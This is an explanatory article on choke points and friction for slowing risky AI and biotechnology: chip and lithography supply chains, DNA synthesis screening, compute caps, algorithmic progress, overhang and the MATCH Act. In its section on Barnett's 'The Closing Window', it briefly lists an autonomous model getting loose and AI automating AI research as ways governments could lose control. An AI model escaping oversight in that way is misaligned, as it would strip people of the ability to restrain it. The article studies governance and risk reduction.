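# Choke points for slowing risky AI and biotechnology development

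## Choke points, friction and the two production chains

A choke point is a stage that a production chain cannot easily avoid and that few actors control. Developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models need specialized chips, most of which come from a single Taiwanese manufacturer. Biologists who want custom DNA usually order it from a commercial supplier. Friction is any cost, delay, check or refusal that slows an activity without necessarily ending it, and a government or supplier can add it at a choke point. People who expect some uses of AI and biotechnology to be dangerous are interested in choke points because friction in the right place may hold back risky work while lawmakers write rules and engineers build defenses.

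The idea owes a good deal to the study of sanctions. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argued that global flows of money, data and goods tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system that banks use for transfers. On the internet, the United States could compel firms to hand over information but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off. A short list of suppliers therefore matters only if somebody has the power to make them refuse to sell.

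### Slowing everyone, a rival or a few

Proposals for friction have different targets, and a choke point that suits one target can be useless for another.

Some people want to slow every AI developer. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) designed a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system that would block the largest AI training runs by restricting compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. They place the controls at chip fabrication, hardware distribution and user access. The system needs the cooperation of every country with a large stock of chips, and they do not assume that there is the political will for this.

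Slowing a rival state requires less cooperation from the rival and more from one's allies. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to Chinese organizations of the chips most relevant to AI and restricted the equipment for making them. These are export controls, rules that require a government license to send goods, software or technology abroad or to certain users. Such controls give the target country a strong reason to build its own supply. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) reported the concern that the American rules would speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency, and the reply that the drive began long before 2022.

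The remaining aim is to slow a few malicious or careless actors while leaving everybody else alone. Most customers of a company that sells synthetic DNA are legitimate, so the company has to screen them rather than refuse them all. Malicious and careless actors also require different measures. A terrorist will look for a supplier that doesn't screen customers, whereas a well-meaning laboratory that never considered misuse will usually follow a rule once there is one.

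### The AI chain

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, but the finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so no newcomer can replace ASML quickly.

Chips come next. Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-center AI processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, and TSMC of Taiwan made most of the advanced ones. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips, sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy.

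Operators then install the chips by the thousand in data centers. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. Most developers rent computing power from firms such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of data through the chips. Engineers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), so lawmakers can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies.

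Training produces a file of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. The developer can keep the weights private and sell access to the model, or release them as an open-weight model that anyone can download. Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less compute per copy than training it, so restrictions on large computing clusters do little to limit the use of copies already in circulation.

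### The biology chain

Biological data include genome sequences and laboratory measurements of what genes and proteins do. Scientists publish much of this soon after collecting it. BlueDot's *Build biological data access controls* proposes restricting the narrow class of data that would give an AI model dangerous skills. It acknowledges that nobody has done the empirical work to confirm that this would cause a meaningful delay.

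In the design step, a researcher decides what to build. Researchers increasingly use biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological systems. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Stanford University and Nvidia announced in February 2025, was trained on more than 128,000 genomes, but it still produces only digital files.

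DNA synthesis turns a digital sequence into a molecule. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) places this step at the "digital-physical boundary". Before making anything, a supplier can carry out synthesis screening, which involves checking the customer and checking the order for sequences of concern, genetic sequences that could contribute to a pathogen's or toxin's ability to do harm.

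Laboratory work comes last and requires equipment, materials and tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and rarely write down. Gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties, is part of this stage. The disputed kind could make pathogens more transmissible or deadly.

The AI chain starts with heavy machinery and ends in a file that anyone can copy, while the biological chain starts with files and ends in a laboratory. This suggests that control can be tightest early in the AI chain and late in the biological one. The experts whom the Federation of American Scientists convened in June 2025 leaned the same way on biology, finding the most promising measures outside the AI model, in synthesis screening and other friction along the supply chain.

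### Four tests of a choke point

Sastry and colleagues apply four tests to an input. It is detectable if outsiders can notice who has it, excludable if someone can deny a user access to it, and quantifiable if a regulator can measure how much a user has. The fourth test is whether only a few suppliers control it. Their ratings, which are judgments rather than measurements, are as follows.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated |
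|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Chips make good choke points because they are physical objects. A large cluster needs land, cooling and a power connection. Its owner can lock users out, and while one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can. A published algorithm has none of these properties, since people can copy it for free without depriving anyone else of it. The American government failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. It failed again with advanced encryption in the 1990s, which Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, attributes largely to how easily code spreads.

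DNA orders fall in between. They are highly detectable because the supplier sees the sequence and the buyer's name before shipping, and the supplier can refuse the order. But the buyer may find a less careful supplier. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) reports that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who screen voluntarily, held an estimated 80 percent of the world market in 2022. Esvelt also warned that benchtop machines could spread DNA synthesis across many laboratories. Harvard's Belfer Center points out that screening in the United States still does not bind the full private market. A regulator can easily measure the length of an order, but there is no comparable unit for its danger. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* (2025) counts only about 150 agents and toxins on the American control lists, and an AI-designed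 sequence might match none of them.

Laboratory skill is a serious obstacle, but it fails most of the tests and gives governments little they can control. Universities can list their graduates, but nobody can take back what a graduate has learned, and participants in the Federation's roundtable found tacit knowledge hard to measure. Skill is also too widespread to police. Esvelt guessed that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the relevant virological skills in 2022. He added that a typical advance from a leading laboratory comes within reach of moderately skilled people in about five years.

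The history of technology bans fits this pattern. Sandberg reviewed bans on technologies from margarine to blinding lasers. None was fully effective, but he concluded that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when there is a single point of decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. The general secrets of nuclear weapons leaked, for example, but control of materials and key components still held proliferation back.

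*Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* points out another advantage of physical controls. If a dangerous project still needs synthetic DNA and specialized equipment, checks on them work about equally well whether AI models are open or closed and whether or not the models' safeguards hold. But this advantage exists only if the project needs the controlled input. A rule about large clusters would not cover a narrow AI model that needs little compute, or a capable general model once algorithmic progress (better methods that lower the compute needed for a given capability) has gone far enough.

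### What the time is for

Friction has drawbacks, and delay is worthwhile only if somebody uses the extra time. The oldest argument for wanting time comes from David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society. In a 1980 book, quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he observed that a society can steer a technology while it is young but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow". The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the second half of this Collingridge dilemma to the groups that form around a technology and want it to continue.

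Collingridge's own remedies included keeping several technical options open and favoring technologies that let people correct mistakes. He also preferred systems of many small units to a few very large ones, a preference in tension with the use of choke points, which depend on concentration. *Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Bullock, draws another lesson for AI, that the government should build up its expertise and authority now and leave heavy restrictions until the need is clear.

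People learn about a technology partly by using it, so delay does not automatically produce knowledge. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this problem in *Technology Speed Limits*. In each period, a firm chooses a scale for its technology, which it can never reduce. The technology is either good or bad, and the firm learns which by scaling up and by letting time pass. Scaling up risks locking in something harmful, while waiting postpones the benefits. The regulator sets a maximum scale for each period, charges the firm nothing for staying within it, and adjusts the cap as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this "adaptive speed limit" gives society the best worst-case guarantee, even when the firm knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm. A firm that stays below the cap has usually seen a reason for caution, and its restraint keeps open the option of stopping later.

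In the model, waiting has a second benefit if the time is also used to fix the harms, especially where harms are harder to fix at larger scale. The result assumes that there is only one firm and that the regulator's cap holds. Choke points affect whether the cap holds, and a rival abroad would break the single-firm assumption.

Differential technology development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom first described, means delaying technologies that raise risk and bringing forward those that lower it. Its core is using the time to fix harms. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) recommended this approach for synthetic biology and AI. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), names three kinds of helpful technology. Safety technologies modify the dangerous thing itself, like code locks on nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies limit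 the damage, and substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as when clean energy replaces fossil fuels.

Sandberg puts more faith in speeding up protective technology than in slowing down risky technology, because one mistaken actor can be enough to release something harmful, while one willing funder can be enough to get a protection built. Both approaches require someone to tell the two kinds of technology apart in advance, which can be hard. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it for the stealth bomber.

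*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) raises a sharper objection, that slowing science can make people less safe. Suppose large organizations, which provide the protection, work at the frontier, while small and possibly hostile groups lag T years behind. If capabilities grow at a rate g each year, and s and o are the shares of capabilities that serve defense and offense, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability is (s/o) × (1 + g)^T. If s equals o and the lag is ten years, the ratio is about 1.63 at 5 percent growth but falls to 1.28 at 2.5 percent.

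By the same formula, if growth stays at the slower 2.5 percent but the small groups' lag increases to twenty years, the ratio returns to 1.64. The objection therefore counts against slowing everyone, but it supports friction that slows only small groups. AI has the opposite effect because it shortens the lag. If it gives small groups half of the capabilities they would otherwise lack, the original ratio of 1.63 drops to 1.24. The argument also assumes that large organizations are the protectors. If the danger is an accident at a leading AI company, a long lag for everyone else offers no protection. Defense may not keep up either, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on it because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction.

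Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, developed the argument for buying time against pandemics into a program with an end point. He started from the premise that in 2022 nobody had publicly identified a virus credibly able to start a new pandemic, and that once somebody did, thousands of people could misuse the finding. States have reasons to hold back, and extremists who want leverage can be deterred somewhat. Zealots, his term for people who want mass death for its own sake, cannot be deterred, and he sees delay and denial as the only options against them.

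"Delay" in his scheme covers both information and physical access. A treaty modeled on the nuclear test ban would forbid the small set of experiments that identify pandemic-capable viruses. It would only need to stop reputable scientists who had not thought about security, because nobody would believe rogue actors' claims without independent verification. Liability and compulsory insurance would make institutions factor the risk of catastrophe into their decisions. He estimates that universal DNA screening would cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. "Detect" means sequencing samples without looking for any particular organism, so that anything spreading exponentially shows up. "Defend" means reliable protective equipment for essential workers, supply chains that survive an outbreak, and germicidal lights in shared buildings.

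All of that takes factories and installation crews. oliviahelens argues in *Biosecurity state capacity* that information and tacit knowledge hold attackers back, while manufacturing and infrastructure hold defenders back, so AI is likely to help attackers sooner. The information side of Esvelt's plan has also weakened faster than the physical side. He counted on computers being unable to predict, without laboratory data, which viruses are dangerous, and BlueDot now says AI models and design tools are eroding that buffer.

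## How much time a restriction can buy

Algorithmic progress weakens a limit on training compute every year. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how long the limit stays effective, but the estimate depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve, which nobody has measured well.

### Caps and freezes

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability takes C FLOP today, and that governments forbid any training run larger than K FLOP. Algorithmic progress divides the requirement by a factor a each year, so after t years it is C/a^t. Once it has fallen to K, developers can reach the capability without breaking the rule. The cap therefore holds for

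t = ln(C/K) / ln(a) years.

A cap set at a tenth of today's requirement (C/K = 10) lasts about 2.1 years if methods improve threefold a year, and about 0.6 years if they improve 60-fold a year. Those rates are the ends of the range that *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) quotes from earlier estimates.

Because of the logarithm, a much stricter cap adds only a little time. Cutting K by another factor of ten doubles the figures, to 4.2 and 1.1 years. An error in C matters just as much. If the capability needs only a tenth of the compute that the regulator assumed, the cap in the example gives no protection. Such errors are likely because, as Barnett points out, nobody knows what a model will be able to do before training it.

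A government could instead slow the growth of compute. Researchers often multiply training compute by the efficiency of the methods and call the product effective compute. If compute grows by a factor g each year and methods improve by a factor a, effective compute grows F-fold in

t = ln(F) / (ln(g) + ln(a)) years.

If compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve threefold, the combined gain reaches 1,000-fold in 2.8 years. If compute is frozen and methods keep improving at the same rate, the same gain takes 6.3 years, so the freeze delays it by 3.5 years.

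These inputs are illustrative. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives fourfold annual growth as the trend of the last decade, attributing about 1.5-fold a year to cheaper hardware and 2.5-fold to higher spending. Recent figures are slightly higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) and *Trends in AI* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI updated in November, both put growth in the largest training runs at about fivefold a year.

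The split between hardware and spending matters for choke points because a ban on better chip-making machines might stop chips from getting cheaper without stopping companies from buying more of them. With methods still improving threefold a year, the 1,000-fold gain would take 3.4 years instead of 2.9, a delay of only about seven months.

Stopping chip production also restricts companies less than freezing training does, because they can reassign the chips they already have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. A company with that split could make its largest run up to ten times bigger without buying a chip, if it gave up its experiments. At the usual growth rate of fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

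### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. Their data ran from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. The 60-fold figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a 2025 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. It covered models from 2023 to 2025. For each of several capability levels, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any before them. A subjectively weighted average of the slopes gave 60-fold a year, but the median was 16-fold. The post's forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

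Lines like these are often based on only a few models, which can give absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance would fall 244-million-fold in a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared individual models in a similar way and found gains from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. It calls the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the estimates and gives a best guess of 10-fold a year for all phases of training, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

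The table applies both formulas across this range, assuming that compute grows fivefold a year when nobody freezes it.

| Yearly improvement in methods | Years a tenfold cap holds | Years to a 1,000-fold gain, compute growing | Years to a 1,000-fold gain, compute frozen | Years bought by the freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 2.6 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
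| 20-fold | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

At Epoch AI's best guess, then, the cap lasts a year and the freeze buys about 15 months.

Which row applies depends on whom the restriction is meant to stop. MIRI measured "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly later developers match a level that somebody has already reached. Some catch up by distillation, in which they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI notes that in an early demonstration, a model called DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. Distillation requires a model that already has the capability, so it cannot help anyone reach a capability that a worldwide cap has kept everybody from reaching. The high rates are therefore a fair guide to how long a rule can keep small groups from capabilities that leading companies already have,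 but they probably overstate how quickly a worldwide cap loses its effect.

Some of the measured progress in algorithms also comes from growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer's advantage was about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. When the results are extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain from better methods exceeds 20,000-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72 percent of the gain at 2023 compute levels, and most of the rest comes from a better balance between model size and training data. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the largest figures are extrapolations across five orders of magnitude. But if they are roughly right, companies have been getting larger gains from a few old ideas by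 scaling them up, and a freeze would end much of that growth.

### Research under a freeze

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so a freeze may reduce a as well as g. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take this idea to its limit by making experimental compute the only input to research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

A is the efficiency of methods and E is experimental compute. A larger β means ideas get harder to find as the field advances, and a larger λ means extra experiments help more. In the long run, methods improve at a rate proportional to the growth of E, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of capabilities.

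An AI system's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. A simple extrapolation suggests that AI systems will complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. But OpenAI's spending forecast implies that compute growth will slow from about 2028. With that slowdown, systems would reach 50 percent reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, and 80 percent reliability would come seven years later than the extrapolation suggests.

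A complete freeze has a larger effect in this model. With E constant, methods keep improving, but by a smaller percentage each year. If β = 1 and methods were improving threefold a year when the freeze began, they would improve 12-fold over the next ten years, compared with 59,000-fold on the old trend. If governments froze experiments as well as capping training runs, the tenfold cap from the first example would last about eight years instead of two.

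The evidence for this model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues found that time horizon rises fairly steadily with compute on logarithmic scales within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, where methods stay the same and compute varies. This supports the link between compute and capability but does not test whether research stalls without new compute for experiments.

Research on past innovations suggests that algorithmic progress might not stall under a limit on compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original researchers had used. Either a cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or a limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of them. Nine needed almost no training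 compute because they were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that chip export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a similar argument, citing DeepSeek-V3 as a model whose developers got close to the frontier despite hardware constraints.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so the count omits failed attempts, later tests at full scale, and the private methods of the leading companies. The compute used to develop a new method has also been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 10^24 FLOP, or hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s. A cap could therefore hinder research more in future than it would have before. But researchers short of compute would presumably waste less of it.

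Counting inventions also understates the importance of scale. The inventors of the Transformer trained all the models in their paper on one machine with eight chips, so even a strict cap would have allowed the discovery. Most of the benefit appeared later, when companies trained far larger Transformers. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of methods and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until compute increases, so if compute is frozen, capability stops at T². They also suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because compute was growing, and might look for methods that suit small runs if it stopped growing.

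### AI that does AI research

The formulas treat *a* as constant, but AI systems that do AI research could raise it. If they doubled the pace of research, a threefold yearly improvement would become ninefold, and any cap would last half as long.

A freeze on chips would buy little time if AI could keep speeding up its own progress without new chips or researchers. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI is to this point, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying compute by 2.7 has added about 6.5 points to the index, and doubling research effort has roughly doubled the efficiency of methods. The feedback loop, in which better AI speeds up AI research, therefore sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15 percent. Engineers at Anthropic, an AI company, reported working four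 times as fast with its models as without them, after a period in which the models gained 16 points. That is about 9 percent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high. By this calculation the loop is still below the threshold, though it seems to be getting stronger.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether recent trends would eventually be enough. His model requires fast growth in both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research that each unit of compute yields. If only the share grows, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, and if only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people slow the research. Both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain, and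 the speed of efficiency gains is the most uncertain of them. His model also leaves out the shortages of compute for training and experiments that a freeze would create. It is therefore weak evidence that a freeze would fail, but it does suggest that governments should not rely on the longer delays in the table once AI does most of the research.

### How governments could lose the option

The arithmetic assumes that a government can enforce its rule. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. He considers a strict regime based on a treaty he and his colleagues drafted in 2025. States would ban training above a compute threshold, move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that undermines the threshold, and check that other states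 did the same. People could keep using existing models.

He describes 15 ways in which governments could lose this option, in four groups, and judges how far each loss can be undone.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developers evade chip monitoring | Governments cannot find existing chips; they cannot track new production | |
| Training thresholds | | Developers can spread a training run over many small clusters; limits on research fail | Algorithmic progress continues; new approaches appear, or models gain dangerous abilities from longer running time |
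| Dangerous models | | | Somebody develops a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases one; an autonomous one gets loose |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody deters violations | Society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder | |

The dangerous models are in the last column because a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 processors to train but only a handful to run. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines, so a state that had deleted a model could not prove it to a rival. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could help build a more dangerous one, so his regime would have to stop systems that automate AI research even if they could not yet do serious harm themselves.

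Mistakes in restricting hardware are easier to correct, because most AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centers. Governments would also find it much easier to track future chip production than to recover chips already sold or smuggled, because there are so few chip factories to watch.

A reversible failure can lead to an irreversible one, so the table does not show which failures are most urgent. States that refuse inspections today could change their minds, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they accepted intrusive inspections under the START nuclear treaties. But Barnett argues that their refusal might in the meantime let somebody develop a dangerous model, which a later agreement could not undo.

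The labels are one researcher's judgments, and he gives no probabilities. He also wants a very high level of assurance, and accepts that his measures matter less to governments that would accept less safety. His claim that restraint for more than a few months would probably require limits on AI research fits the fast end of his range, but at threefold annual progress, a tenfold cap would last two years without such limits. His case for acting early is stronger because it does not depend on the exact rate of progress. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or which model will be the first dangerous one, so governments may discover the limit only after passing it. He recommends steps that cost relatively little now, including tracking chips and keeping the chip supply chain concentrated.

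### The overhang objection

Critics of a pause argue that developers would quickly make up the delayed progress once it ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says an overhang exists to the extent that leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more training compute.

Suppose governments ban larger training runs for three years, while available compute grows fourfold a year and training methods become three times as efficient each year. When the ban ends, developers have 64 times as much compute and methods 27 times as efficient. Effective compute could then jump about 1,700-fold, to where it would have been without the ban. Such a jump may be worse than steady growth, because safety researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between, and society no time to adjust to them.

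The size of the jump depends on what the pause covers. If factories also stop making AI chips, the 64-fold gain in compute disappears and only the 27-fold gain from methods remains. If governments stop chip production but allow training on existing chips, developers would use better methods as they find them, leaving little room for a jump when the restriction ends. Progress would continue at a slower pace and speed up again as new chips arrived, though a very large data center takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI.

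Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, propose a worldwide moratorium of this kind on new AI chips. Chip factories are expensive and fragile, and rival states can easily check that they are idle. Barnett and colleagues believe a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without limits on research. The simple formula supports this only if the dangerous capability is very far away, because methods that improve threefold a year become about 3.5 billion times as efficient in 20 years. Their claim depends on something like the model of Whitfill and colleagues, in which research slows sharply when compute stops growing.

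*Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that a sharp jump is more likely when a pause holds back a single input while everything else continues. A reader replies in a comment that three new generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, would let a billion dollars buy 64 times as much computing power. The recent trend is much slower. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49 percent a year since 2023, or 3.3-fold over three years. At that rate, most of a 64-fold increase would have to come from buying more chips, and investors may hesitate to pay for chips that nobody is allowed to use for large training runs.

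There is little historical evidence for the objection. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside cause paused progress and rapid catching up followed. The closest match was the land speed record, which rose little between 1939 and 1963, then rose sharply when drivers began to use jet engines. Jet engines had kept improving because aircraft needed them. AI chips have no comparable outside market, so a long pause in AI would probably slow their development too. The search is weak evidence because few governments have banned a technology and later lifted the ban completely. The paper still describes an overhang as plausible, though not the most likely result.

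Governments could also end a pause gradually. If they raised the cap on training compute fourfold each year, developers would still benefit immediately from methods they had worked out during the pause, but training compute would grow at its pre-pause rate.

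## Machines that make chips

Compute is easier to restrict because few companies can make AI chips, partly because the lithography machines that print them are hard to build. Since 2019, the United States has tried to keep the best of these machines out of China.

### How the machines print a chip

A chip starts as part of a silicon disc called a wafer. A coating machine covers the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that changes when light hits it. The lithography machine then shines light onto a mask that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and its optics project a smaller image of that pattern onto the photoresist. The machine exposes one small area, moves the wafer and repeats until it has covered the whole wafer. Other tools wash away part of the photoresist, etch the material underneath or add new material. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers, which have to line up to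 within a few nanometers (billionths of a meter).

The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. In a dense pattern, the narrowest line that a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ / NA,

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. Engineers can reduce k by improving the process, but not below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometers and hold a film of very pure water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. These "immersion" machines therefore cannot print dense lines narrower than about 36 nanometers in one exposure. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, so even with an NA of only 0.33 the limit is about 10.

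Chipmakers can get past the DUV limit with multipatterning, which splits a dense pattern into several sparser ones and prints them in turn. This allows immersion machines to make chips at the 7 nm "node", which is the name of a generation of technology rather than the size of any part. But every extra exposure takes machine time and could ruin the chip. If 30 extra steps each ruined 2 percent of the chips, for example, the yield (the share of chips that work) would fall to 55 percent.

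Factories that have only DUV machines eventually reach a limit on how advanced their chips can be. According to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, which the AI Futures Project wrote in 2026 with the publication The Substrate, China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, makes 7 nm chips using only DUV machines. SMIC has also tried to make 5 nm chips, apparently without a viable yield.

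### Why only ASML sells EUV machines

An EUV machine makes light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, which turns them into a glowing plasma. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Each machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on about 5,100 suppliers.

An industry consortium began commercial development of EUV in 1997, and ASML joined two years later. ASML shipped demonstration machines between 2006 and 2008, but chipmakers did not use EUV in commercial production until 2019. ASML could afford to wait because its main customers, TSMC, Intel and Samsung, invested in the company. Its Japanese competitors, Canon and Nikon, never got EUV machines to work reliably enough to sell.

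A newcomer would also struggle to buy the parts. The German optics company Zeiss makes the mirrors in a subsidiary that works only for ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. ASML bought its light-source supplier, Cymer, in 2013, and its contracts forbid core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. ASML is almost as dominant in immersion DUV, where it had 98.7 percent of the market in 2024 and Nikon had the rest.

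### Refusing machines, parts and repairs

In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China. Chinese chipmakers turned to DUV machines instead. The American equipment controls of October 2022 and Dutch limits on some DUV machines in 2023 slowed these purchases but did not end them. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and that more than 300 are probably now running in China. Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made in factories that use DUV machines. Some Chinese factories can still legally import the NXT:1980Di, an immersion machine capable of 7 nm production.

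Refusing new sales leaves the installed machines running, so the effect builds up slowly. The AI Futures Project estimates that China imported about 180 DUV machines from 2021 to 2024, or 45 a year. If a fleet of 300 machines stopped receiving those 45 a year, it would be 13 percent smaller after one year than it would otherwise have been, and 38 percent smaller after four.

Withholding repairs could work faster. Lithography machines need regular calibration, software updates and spare parts, which come largely from ASML. If a tenth of the fleet also broke down for good each year, the shortfall would be 22 percent after one year and 59 percent after four. The breakdown rate is invented, and the calculation treats all machines alike although many make ordinary chips. Nobody knows how long Chinese engineers could keep the machines running without ASML's help. Critics of a service ban told the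 Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, which IO+ cites, that the engineers might take apart, modify and copy the machines.

Controls on components make it harder to repair machines and to build competing ones. China's experimental EUV machine, for instance, reportedly contains parts from older ASML machines. Controls on materials also offer leverage. Chinese companies supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist for the main kinds of DUV machine, so even a Chinese-built EUV machine might depend on photoresist from Japan.

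### The MATCH Act

The United States can control American exports directly, but it needs the Netherlands and Japan to restrict theirs. The MATCH Act, which members of both parties introduced in April 2026, would put a deadline on that cooperation. Under the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), the process would run as follows:

1. Within 60 days, the Commerce and State Departments list the equipment and the Chinese factories to restrict.
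2. Allied countries have 150 days from the law's enactment to adopt equivalent controls. The departments can extend this once, by up to 90 days.
3. If a country does not comply, the Commerce Department applies American controls to that country's machines, either directly or by restricting essential components.

The bill would extend American jurisdiction to any machine with more than "zero percent" American content. It covers all immersion DUV machines, and its definition of servicing includes remote troubleshooting and training as well as repairs. Its countrywide ban exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China.

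The test for adding other equipment is close to a legal definition of a choke point. Officials would ask whether China or another "country of concern" already makes enough of a comparable tool to meet 75 percent of those countries' demand. If so, the tool would generally not qualify, because withholding it would achieve little.

The House version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), gives allies more time. They would have 240 days, with a possible 60-day extension, and the measure would expire after five years. Both versions acknowledge that Chinese companies could use an extension to stockpile machines. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on April 22 and that lawmakers moved in July to attach it and two other export-control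 measures to the annual defense bill.

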